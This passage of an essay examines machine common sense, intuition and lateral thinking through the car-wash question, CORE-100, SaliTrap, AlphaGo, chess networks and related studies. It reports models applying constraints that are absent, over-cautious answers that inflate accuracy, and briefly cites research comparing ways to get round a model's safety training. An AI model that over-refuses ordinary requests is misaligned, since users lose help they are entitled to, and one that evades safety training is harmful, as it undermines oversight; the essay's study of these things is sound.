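The question seems clear enough that "walk" is not a fair answer, though some people disagree. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think it* includes social media users who found the question unclear, one of whom called it a "stupid and unclear example". On this reading, the car might already be at the car wash, for example. *The Car Wash Test*, an essay on Substack, replies that when a speaker mentions nothing unusual, the listener assumes that the car is with its owner, that it runs and that the owner wants it washed. Someone whose car was already at the car wash also could not drive there in it, and would have little reason to ask. The models' explanations are further evidence against this reading, because they are about distance and fuel and hardly ever about where the car might be.

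A second explanation is that the model lacks the knowledge. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found evidence against this. With the distance set at 100 metres, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the plain question wrongly in all 20 runs. When Jo then asked "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20. Jo acknowledges that this follow-up is a strong hint, and a model might also change its answer just because the user seems unhappy with it.

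Models that correct themselves without a hint provide better evidence. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks tested chat apps in May 2026, running each setting once. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with thinking switched off, and all except GPT-5.4 passed with it on. Extra thinking adds no facts about car washes, so the three that passed must have had the knowledge already. In an earlier run, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its written reasoning, but then began to treat the question as a riddle and finished with "walk".

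The third explanation fits these cases best. The model has the knowledge, but a more prominent detail, the short distance, outweighs it.

### Changing the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this explanation by changing the distance. A language model computes a probability for every word that could come next, and with an open-weight model researchers can read those probabilities directly. Li and colleagues gave seven such models the question, followed by the word "Final:", and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

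s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model leans towards walking, and a negative score means it leans towards driving. A score of 2.2 corresponds to odds of about nine to one for walking.

The team computed this score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving if it is far.

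Distance should make no difference to the car wash question, because the car has to be there whether the car wash is next door or in the next town. If a model treated this constraint as decisive, its score would be below zero and the same at every distance. If it treated the constraint as only one consideration among several, its score would fall with distance, as it does for coffee, but would be lower throughout.

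All seven models showed the second pattern. The car wash curve closely followed the shape of the coffee curve, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, and the constraint lowered the car wash curve by a roughly constant amount. In six models, the drop was too small to outweigh the effect of a short distance.

| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Switches to driving for coffee | Switches to driving for the car wash |
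|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | at 10 km | at 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | at 5 km | at 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | at 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | at 500 m | drives at every distance |

Qwen3-32B recommends walking to a car wash a kilometre away, even though the car has to be there to be washed. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly at every distance, but its preference for driving also varies with distance. It has little preference for walking even when the errand is to get coffee 10 metres away, so even a weak effect from the need to bring the car is enough to make it choose driving.

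These scores measure a model's first reaction, before it has written any reasoning, which limits what we can conclude from them. GPT-OSS-20B leaned towards walking even to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, which it would surely not recommend if it reasoned briefly first. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that succeeded here, was right in only one of ten runs of Opper's test, which asked for reasoning.

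A model also doesn't need a flat curve to give good advice. When Li and colleagues varied the distance over which someone had to carry a heavy purchase home, four of six models chose correctly at every distance, although their curves still sloped. Treating the constraint as one consideration among others can be enough if the model gives it a lot of weight.

### Taking the constraint away

A model that answers "drive" may have recognised that the car has to be at the car wash, or it may favour driving in general. To find out which, someone has to ask a matching question in which the car isn't needed, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that favours driving in general would still say "drive" instead of switching to "walk".

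Li and colleagues built CORE-100 for this purpose, a benchmark of 100 everyday scenarios in two versions each. In the active version a hidden constraint applies, and in the removed version a small edit takes it away. One scenario changes a couch, which is too heavy to carry, into a lamp, which isn't. Let p_A be how often a model picks the action that the constraint calls for when the constraint applies, and p_R how often it picks that same action when the constraint is gone. Selectivity is the difference:

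S = p_A − p_R

A model scores 1 if it always responds correctly to the constraint and 0 if it ignores it, even if it gets every active question right by always picking the cautious action.

Claude Opus 4.6 was right on every active question, so its p_A was 1.00. But it picked the cautious action in 18% of the removed questions (p_R = 0.18), which gives a selectivity of 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. The human raters had a p_A of 0.965 and a p_R of 0.098, so their selectivity was 0.867. They missed a few constraints that Opus 4.6 caught, but they were less likely to pick the cautious action when the constraint had been removed.

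| Who answered | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Most tests of trick questions report only p_A, which overstates a model's performance when the model applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones. All ten models in the study did so. Measured against average accuracy over both versions, the overstatement is half the difference between the two error rates, (p_R − (1 − p_A)) / 2. Opus 4.6 has an average accuracy of (1.00 + 0.82) / 2, or 0.91, so p_A alone overstates its performance by nine percentage points. The human raters also applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, but their overstatement was only about three points.

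BrainBench scores its questions one at a time in this way, and Opus 4.6 also came first there. On CORE-100, it came first on the active questions but only fourth in selectivity.

#### How good is the human score?

The human score is biased upward because the same ratings decided which scenarios went into the benchmark. Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of them agreed on the action. This rule guarantees a human p_A of at least 0.8 and a p_R of at most 0.2, and therefore a selectivity of at least 0.6, however the raters did on the rejected scenarios. New raters would probably score below 0.867. The three best models, at 0.83 to 0.88, may therefore be level with people or slightly ahead, while GPT-5.4's 0.61 is probably a real shortfall.

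The car wash scenario seems to have failed this selection. It is A1-001 in an earlier benchmark by the same team, and that identifier is on the list of scenarios that still did not pass after a rewrite. Li and colleagues don't say which condition it failed. The reason may have been as minor as unnatural wording, but the car wash, the most famous example of the problem, might also be less clear-cut than the scenarios that replaced it.

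#### Where models still miss the constraint

Most of the constraints that models missed in CORE-100 were of the car wash type, in which an object must be at the destination. The ten models chose the right action in 73% of these cases and in at least 92% of cases of every other type. When someone was going across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

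Results varied widely between models. On the 16 scenarios of this type, GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. Opus 4.6's remaining errors are mainly due to excess caution, such as advising someone to drive when a short walk would do. This is also a failure of common sense, but it attracts less attention, perhaps because it is less embarrassing.

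### Pointing out the problem and carrying on

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that cannot work, with added numbers that make them look like calculation problems. In one, a shopper plans to pay at a supermarket with 28 amusement park tokens and asks how much change to expect after the store's discount. A good answer is that supermarkets don't take amusement park tokens.

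Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases, and eight of the twelve models scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues themselves note that these figures do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The team used language models to write the requests and kept those that made a strong model fail. If a model spotted the trap too easily, another model rewrote the request to hide it better. Opus 4.7 was one of the four models whose failures guided the selection, so its score partly reflects that process. The benchmark also has no human baseline, and some of its traps would catch many people. One request is for an economical navigation plan in an area with a magnetic field of 15,000 gauss, where a compass doesn't work.

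Models often pointed out the problem and then did the calculation anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of all cases, and in another 27.1% it pointed out the problem and declined. So when it raised the problem early in its answer, it still did the calculation about 62% of the time, compared with about 20% for Claude Opus 4.7. The paper reports a higher figure for GLM-5.1, 86.2%, because it leaves out the cases in which the model declined.

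Carrying on is not always a serious fault. If a model warns the shopper that the tokens probably won't be accepted, then works out the change in case they are, its advice is usable. But missing knowledge can't explain these cases, because the model has just stated the relevant fact.

Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models, removed the story, and asked only whether the relevant fact was true. This time, between 90% and 97% of the answers were correct. They conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. That is plausible for these cases but unsurprising, since the models had already mentioned the problem the first time. The experiment did not cover requests where a model never mentioned the problem, which are the ones where the knowledge might be missing.

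### Instructions that help and instructions that hurt

If the knowledge is there, a suitable instruction should bring it out. Jo tried several on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 runs each:

- Telling the model that it was an expert adviser made no difference, and it was still wrong every time.
- Adding the facts, including that the car was parked in the user's driveway, raised its score to 30%.
- Telling it instead to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering raised its score to 85%, with no new facts.

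Success seems to have depended on how the model stated the task. In all 17 successful runs it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described getting the person there. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so once the car is in the task statement, the rest of the answer tends to take it into account.

The same instruction can also fail in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 runs when the instruction was in a prompt of about ten lines. When Jo put the instruction in the prompt of more than 60 lines that runs InterviewMate, a coaching system for job interviews, the model's score fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another.

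Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one run the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, and ended by telling the user to drive. This explanation is plausible, but the long prompt differed in other ways too, such as telling the model to play a candidate in a job interview, a setting unrelated to the car wash question. Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without the instruction, so the model may have been able to answer correctly without it.

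A general warning also helped on SaliTrap. When Wu and colleagues told GLM-5.1 to check first whether the task's real-world conditions were met, its score rose from 25.9% to 57.4%. Because the warning contained no facts about tokens or compasses, this improvement is better evidence that the model already had the knowledge than asking again about the fact alone would be.

But a model can do well on all these tests by being suspicious. SaliTrap contains no perfectly sensible requests, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. Li and colleagues checked for this by trying three general instructions on four models, using both versions of each CORE-100 scenario. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction reliably improved selectivity, and by just 0.04. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was missing, cut DeepSeek R1's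 selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. It hardly changed the model's answers to the active questions, but made it apply constraints where there were none.

An instruction to be careful can therefore make a model more cautious without making it better at telling when caution is needed. Jo tested the instruction on only one question, which had one right answer, so we don't know whether it does more than make the model cautious.

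### Newer models

The original question is now a poor test. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says of the viral examples, "it's been learned". On a later page from Opper, one model supports its answer by citing other models that pass the test.

None of these studies includes a model released since September 2026, such as GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. High scores on Humanity's First Exam suggest that the newest models rarely miss an obvious constraint. But the exam's variants keep the logic of each question the same, so they can't reveal whether a model also finds constraints where there are none. No published result yet shows whether the newest models are as selective as people.

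### People make similar mistakes

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Shane Frederick, who made the problem famous in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005), reported that people do much better on a version with harder numbers, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more. They can evidently do the arithmetic, but $1.10 splits so neatly into a dollar and ten cents that many of them answer the bat version without doing it.

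Models show a similar effect. In the earlier benchmark by Li and colleagues, 19 scenarios came with a strong, a medium and a weak version of the misleading detail. Average accuracy was 70% with the strong version and 84% with the weak one.

People can also keep a wrong answer after seeing why it is wrong. Andrew Meyer and Frederick ran 59 studies, mostly on the bat and ball, for *The Formation and Revision of Intuitions* (2023). Many participants stuck to their first answer even when faced with simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Similarly, some models mention the constraint and then recommend walking.

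The misleading detail in the Moses illusion is a name. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described the illusion in *From Words to Meaning* (1981) and found that it disappears if the question names Nixon instead. Moses is similar enough to Noah that people miss the error.

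So a lapse of this kind does not show that the person or model lacks the knowledge. It still counts against common sense as premise 1 uses the term, which includes applying knowledge unprompted. Models have most of the knowledge these tests require, but they apply it less reliably than a careful person would, and how far they fall short varies greatly between models.

Models' mistakes are also more alike than people's. With thinking off, the four GPT models that chorrocks tested gave the same wrong answer word for word, whereas 10,000 people disagreed with one another. A second opinion from a closely related model may therefore be worth little. On SaliTrap, two versions of DeepSeek V4 shared 85% of their combined failures, while Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek R1 shared 46%. A check by another developer's model would catch more mistakes, although all twelve models failed on the same 207 requests.

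## Can a machine have intuition?

A model that tells someone to walk to the car wash has made the kind of mistake people make when they trust a first impression, so machines can make snap judgements. Premise 2 depends on whether those judgements can be as good as an expert's, and in which fields.

### Intuition as recognition

In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), Simon writes that expert intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." He imagines a woman in Singapore telling two friends about a recipe. When one asks how long the dish should stay in the oven, she answers at once, and adds that she has no rules for such things, only intuition and experience. Simon thinks she has summed up what psychologists had learned about experts: a cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer.

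On this account, intuition is no more mysterious than recognizing a friend's face. People do that instantly, but they can't say which features they used or describe the face well enough for a stranger to pick it out of a crowd.

Much of the evidence comes from chess. Simon and William Chase estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. A master who plays many weaker opponents at once has hardly any time to look ahead and chooses moves mostly by recognition. According to Simon, masters play only a little worse this way than they do in tournaments.

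Simon believed computers could already do this. His programs used productions, which are rules of the form "if these cues are present, take this action". A medical program might have a rule that certain symptoms call for a certain test. Hubert Dreyfus thought no collection of such rules would ever amount to expertise.

### Dreyfus's argument against rules

*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) describes how a person learns a skill. A chess beginner follows rules about counting pieces and controlling the centre. With experience, the player starts to see whole situations, such as a weakness on the king's side. To a master, the right move "just pops into his head". Dreyfus and Dreyfus see no reason to think that the beginner's rules still play any part, and they observe that experts who go back to following rules become halting and clumsy. If they are right,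 a program built from the rules that experts recite captures how beginners play.

Neural networks, which include language models, have no such rules. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the inputs produce the right outputs. What the network has learned is spread across these strengths, and its designers usually can't list the cues it responds to. This fits Simon's account of intuition well, though he chose a different kind of program. The argument against rules also doesn't apply to neural networks. The Dreyfus brothers acknowledged this in 1992, writing that there was "no obvious theoretical reason" why neural networks could not succeed at chess.

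The brothers still doubted that a network would generalise as people do. They retell a legend about an army that trained a network to spot tanks among trees. It did very well until someone tested it on new photographs. All the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Any set of examples is consistent with many generalisations, and the brothers argued that a network would need something like a human brain and upbringing to settle on the one a person would. They also expected that networks trained on the same cases might disagree completely about new ones. Language models have instead tended to make the same mistakes as one another.

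Dreyfus's *What Computers Still Can't Do* has separate chapters on the body and on human needs, and these arguments don't depend on how a program works. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggest that common sense is mostly know-how. A child plays with liquids and solids for years and learns how they behave without having a theory of them. The brothers conclude that a network would need a humanlike body, with our emotions and our vulnerability to injury, to learn the same things from its own experience.

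The scores on SimpleBench count against the strong form of this claim. Language models have never handled a physical object, yet the best of them answer written questions about everyday objects roughly as well as people do. They evidently learned a good deal from text written by people who have bodies. The claim holds up better for physical skill, since nobody learns to hammer in a nail by reading about it.

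Dreyfus's point about relevance has lasted best. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he recalls that Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, expected a few million stored facts to solve the problem of common sense. Dreyfus thought storing facts was easy and the real difficulty was knowing which ones mattered at a given moment. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, jockey and past races. But a good bettor who hears that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner, sees that this matters too. The car wash question is a small case of the same problem.

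Dreyfus argued that things matter to people because people have needs, and that machines have none. This is not much of an obstacle in games, because the rules determine who wins and training can use winning as the goal. Outside games, people have to define success for the machine, and if they define it badly, the machine develops excellent intuition for the wrong goal.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, combined something like intuition with calculation. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can work through all the possibilities. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of network that reduce how many possibilities the program has to examine.

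A policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. The team trained one on 30 million positions from games between people until it could predict an expert's next move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy by having it play earlier versions of itself. Without looking ahead, the improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move.

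A value network estimates who will win from a given position. Its training set was another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000 games.

During a match, AlphaGo used these networks to steer a search. It ran many simulations from the current position, and at each step a simulation followed the move with the highest total of two numbers:

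Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves worth exploring. P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is how often the search has tried the move, T is how often it has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo evaluated it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end. After the last simulation, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

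At first P dominates, so the search concentrates on moves that look natural. Later Q dominates, and an unnatural move can win, as in this made-up example. Suppose c is 1 and the position is even, so that Q is 0 for the obvious move. That move has a P of 0.4, and the search has tried it 8,000 times out of 10,000, so its bonus has shrunk to 0.4 × 100 / 8,001, or 0.005. The search has never tried a strange move with a P of 0.0001, so that move's bonus is 0.0001 × 100 / 1, or 0.01. This is larger, so the search tries the strange move. If the resulting position looks good and the move's Q rises to 0.2, the search will keep returning to it.

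Something like this seems to have happened in March 2016, when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo won the second game after playing move 37, which, according to Google, had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. A network trained on human games would have been unlikely to propose the move, so the search must have overridden the network's initial assessment. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value by playing against itself, since human games could not have taught it. The post adds that this training was partly random, so a second AlphaGo trained the same way might never have found the move.

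Lee won the fourth game with the help of his own move 78, which Google also put at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's search spends very little time on moves it rates as so unlikely, which may be why it was unprepared for this one. AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Researchers later found a serious weakness in other strong Go programs.

Proposing options and then checking them is close to what human experts do. Silver and colleagues suggest this too, noting that in an earlier match AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's Deep Blue did in its chess match against Garry Kasparov. The objection's picture of a machine that "only computes" is a poor description of AlphaGo, though it fits Deep Blue fairly well.

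### Chess without search

If the networks in such a program have real intuition, they should still play well when nothing checks their suggestions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested this in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), originally titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*.

The team took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, spent a twentieth of a second estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, and the team trained a network to predict them. To choose a move, they ran the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and played the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching through the opponent's possible replies.

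In blitz games, where each side has only a few minutes, the network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this from memory, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. It also fully solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33% of which began from a position in the training data.

Against other programs on the same site, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Ratings against people and against programs may not be comparable. People resign lost games, whereas programs play on, and the network was bad at finishing off won games because it rated many moves equally. It also made occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely. To help the network finish won games, the team let Stockfish choose among its top five moves when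 all of them seemed certain to win. The rating therefore includes a little outside help, though only in games that were almost certainly won.

The team also held a tournament between programs, some of which played both with and without search. AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program with the same design. The tournament ratings are on a different scale from the 2895 rating.

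| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | – | 2299 | – |

Search raised Leela's rating by 566 points over that of its policy network alone. Under the standard Elo formula, the version with search would take about 96% of the points in a match between the two. The network's intuition is good enough to beat nearly all human players, but checking it with search still makes a large difference.

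Leela has since improved. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a newer Leela network that needs only one pass to choose a move, instead of one for each legal move. BT4 beat a human player rated above 2100 by five games to none, but five games are few and 2100 is well below grandmaster level, so the match adds little to the Lichess result. Networks of this family can also judge some positions that are hard to calculate. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows one recognising a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can never break down. A program that only calculates may keep rating such a position as a win for the stronger side, because every line it examines ends with that side's extra pieces still on the board.

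Language models have had more trouble with chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, its authors knew of none that played at competition level by reasoning in words. In chess, at least, machines developed expert intuition well before they could find good moves through verbal reasoning, the reverse of what the objection would suggest.

### When is intuition worth trusting?

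Chess and Go suit this kind of learning unusually well. Daniel Kahneman is known for showing how often intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuition is often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two tried to work out when each of them was right and found that they mostly agreed.

Klein had expected fire commanders to compare at least two plans, but they usually thought of only one. They ran through it in their heads, changed it if they saw a problem, and moved on to another plan only if they couldn't fix the first. In another study, nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers went through particular cases with them, they found that the nurses were using real signs, some of which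 were not yet in the medical literature.

Kahneman and Klein accept Simon's definition and derive two conditions for skilled intuition from it. The situation must contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Cues can be reliable without guaranteeing the outcome. In poker, for example, a good player loses many hands but wins more in the long run. Stock picking mostly lacks reliable cues, because any public sign that a share will rise has already raised its price. Forecasting politics many years ahead lacks them too, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at it than people who read newspapers.

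Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself and making his predictions come true. His confidence must have grown with every case, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is generally a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

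Neither condition requires a brain. The first is as strict for machines as for people, because no amount of training will find a pattern that isn't there. The second is often much easier for machines to meet. A nurse might see a few thousand babies in a career, whereas a network could learn from the records of millions, if somebody had recorded the right signs. Machines can also fall into the doctor's trap. A program that sends police wherever they made arrests last year will produce more arrests in those places, and the new figures will seem to justify sending them there.

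### Predicting the results of experiments

Science is a harder test of intuition than chess. It has regularities, but experiments are slow, and no researcher sees more than a small fraction of the results in a field.

Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues compared language models with neuroscientists in *Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results* (2024). Their benchmark, BrainBench, shares its name with Tang's test of everyday reasoning but is unrelated to it. Each item asks the test-taker to pick the genuine summary of a recent paper over a version with the same background and methods but a different result. Guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only the answers of those with the most expertise in the topic raised the human score to 66.2%.

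The models wrote out no reasoning. Luo and colleagues measured how probable each version was according to the model and counted the more probable one as its choice, so the study is close to a pure test of intuition. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the result, so they must have been using the background and methods too, not just picking the summary that read more naturally. The team also found no sign that the models had memorised the papers. Even so, choosing between two finished summaries is easier than predicting a result from an experiment's plan alone.

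Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a task closer to real prediction in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). They gave it the materials from 70 US survey experiments and had it predict 476 effects, such as how far a message would shift people's opinions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern, and it did at least as well as human forecasters. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data, the correlation was 0.90. GPT-4 was better at telling large effects from small ones than at estimating their size, which it tended to overstate.

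*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues, shows the effect of feedback most clearly. The researchers had models predict which of two AI research ideas, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, had worked better in tests. They further trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and let it look up earlier papers. It then got 77% right on 1,585 new pairs, all published after the original model's training data ended. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model of the time, did no better than chance without that training, even though it could look up the same papers.

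The team also recruited 25 experts to answer a set of questions about language processing. The experts got 48.9% right and the trained system got 64.4%. These percentages would fit 22 and 29 right answers out of 45, and with so few questions the size of the lead is uncertain. But the experts did no better than chance, as we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's second condition. Researchers read many papers, but they seldom have to predict which of two ideas will work better and then find out whether they were right, while the trained system had done so 6,000 times.

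All three studies used old models, and o3's failure in particular may be weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The models' advantage over experts has probably not shrunk since.

### Where feedback is rare

Coups, outbreaks of war and government collapses are hard to learn from because there are few past cases and they differ in important ways. The outcome may take years to become clear, and nobody finds out what would have happened if the leaders had chosen differently. AlphaGo could make up for a lack of human games by playing against itself, because the rules of Go are known exactly. A machine can also play millions of simulated wars, but it will learn how the simulation works, so its intuition will be only as good as the simulation's assumptions.

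No human general or minister has been through enough wars to develop a reliable intuition for how they begin, either, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions give no reason to trust their hunches more than a machine's. A machine's lack of intuition is therefore a weak argument that humans are better at judging one-off events.

People may still have an advantage in parts of such an event. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are usually expert at some of their tasks and not at others. A diplomat who has never dealt with a coup has still spent decades sensing when someone across a table is frightened or bluffing, and has often learned soon afterwards whether the impression was right. Similarly, a machine that has never dealt with a coup may have had a lot of practice at finding security holes in software or writing persuasive messages, with much quicker feedback on both.

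### Does intuition need consciousness?

Some people would reply that none of this is real intuition, because a network produces numbers rather than hunches, and AlphaGo has no subjective experience when it rates a move highly.

That may be so, but the conscious part of human intuition is mostly the result. Simon stresses that people cannot consciously observe how they recognise a friend, and the nurses knew that a baby was ill before they knew how they knew. If this processing happens outside awareness even in people, it is hard to see why a machine would need awareness to do it.

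A better version of the reply is that consciousness does something useful. Perhaps a feeling of unease makes an expert stop and look again when a situation only seems familiar. Kahneman and Klein count noticing that something is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. If machines can't do this without consciousness, their plans will go wrong in unfamiliar situations, and tests can show whether that happens. Otherwise, the missing feeling makes no difference to the plan.

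## Can a machine think laterally?

Intuition draws on what has usually worked in similar situations, so it doesn't help when the usual approach is what keeps someone stuck. Edward de Bono, a Maltese physician and author, coined the term "lateral thinking" in the 1960s for ways of getting unstuck. He contrasted it with "vertical" thinking, which is reasoning step by step from the way a problem already looks. According to *Lateral Thinking*, Penguin's page for his 1967 book, he argued that vertical thinking often hinders new ideas.

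In *How lateral thinking can help us find better ideas*, de Bono (2009) says that the purpose of lateral thinking is to "cut across patterns", and that the resulting idea may be invisible beforehand but has to be logical in hindsight. *Lateral Thinking (DeBono)*, a summary of his theory, adds that he recommended using chance because the ideas he was after are unlikely to come up in the normal course of events.

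A machine could find good but improbable ideas by producing many ideas and keeping the few that pass a check, if good ideas are easy to recognise once produced. This could work even for a language model, which we would expect to be bad at improbable ideas because it generates words by probability.

### The candle problem

The psychologist Karl Duncker devised the best-known test of this kind in the 1930s. A person gets a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and has to fix the candle upright on a wall. Many people try to tack the candle to the wall or stick it there with melted wax. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. People see the box as a container for tacks, so they don't think of using it as a shelf. Duncker called this functional fixedness.

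Robert Adamson repeated the experiment with larger groups in 1952. When the box was empty, 86% of participants solved the problem, but when it held the tacks, only 41% did.

Dropping the assumption that the box is a container is lateral thinking. People often find the answer through what psychologists call "insight", a sudden change in how someone sees a problem. But a methodical person could also find it by going through the objects one by one and asking what else each could do. Divergent thinking means producing many different ideas, such as thirty uses for a box. Someone could be good at that and still not think of the box when they need a shelf for a candle.

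### Puzzles that a model already knows

Asking a language model to solve the candle problem reveals very little about whether it can think laterally, because the solution is in many psychology textbooks. Memorised answers can inflate a test score. A model that has memorised the answers to 40% of the puzzles in a test and can solve 30% of the others will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 58%, nearly twice its score on the puzzles it hadn't memorised.

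Yifan Jiang and colleagues tried to stop models from relying on memorised answers in *BRAINTEASER* (2023), a benchmark of about 1,100 multiple-choice puzzles. In one puzzle, a man shaves every day but still has a long beard, because he is a barber who shaves other people. The researchers reworded each puzzle and also moved its trick to a new setting, where a model that had only memorised the original answer would fail. In the new version of the barber puzzle, someone goes to class every day but never does any homework, because he is the teacher.

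ChatGPT got about 63% of the puzzles about situations right, while people got about 92%. It did no worse when the puzzles were moved to new settings, so it was not answering mainly from memory. But it got all three versions of a puzzle right only about 40% of the time, compared with 89% for people. The gap closed in 2024, when a model trained specifically for such puzzles scored 98% on this type in a public contest on the same benchmark, though it may only have learned how the puzzle writers think.

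Another way to detect memorised answers is to remove the trick from a puzzle. In one old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother, which people miss if they assume that surgeons are men. *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), by Shelly Soffer and colleagues, tested models on a version in which the surgeon was explicitly the boy's father. Some models still gave the original answer, that the surgeon must be his mother.

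In *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025), Simeng Han and colleagues gave models brainteasers that can be solved either with a short, clever argument or by working through the possibilities. Models often found the clever argument, but sometimes they worked through the possibilities even when a shortcut was available. Tang's more recent BrainBench tests some of the same skills, since many of its trick questions require dropping an assumption.

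### Unusual uses for tools

*MacGyver* (2023), by Yufei Tian and colleagues, is closer to the candle problem. It is named after a television hero who escapes danger using household objects, and it contains more than 1,600 practical problems in which the obvious tool is missing and something else has to be used instead. Some have no solution, so a good answer may be to say so.

People did well on familiar kinds of problem and badly on those that needed specialist knowledge. GPT-4 and the other models attempted a wider range of problems but often proposed physically impossible steps. So they had plenty of unusual ideas but were bad at telling which ones would work. Having GPT-4 check its plan step by step reduced these errors. GPT-4 is now an old model, and later ones have had far more training in checking their own reasoning.

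### Counting and scoring ideas

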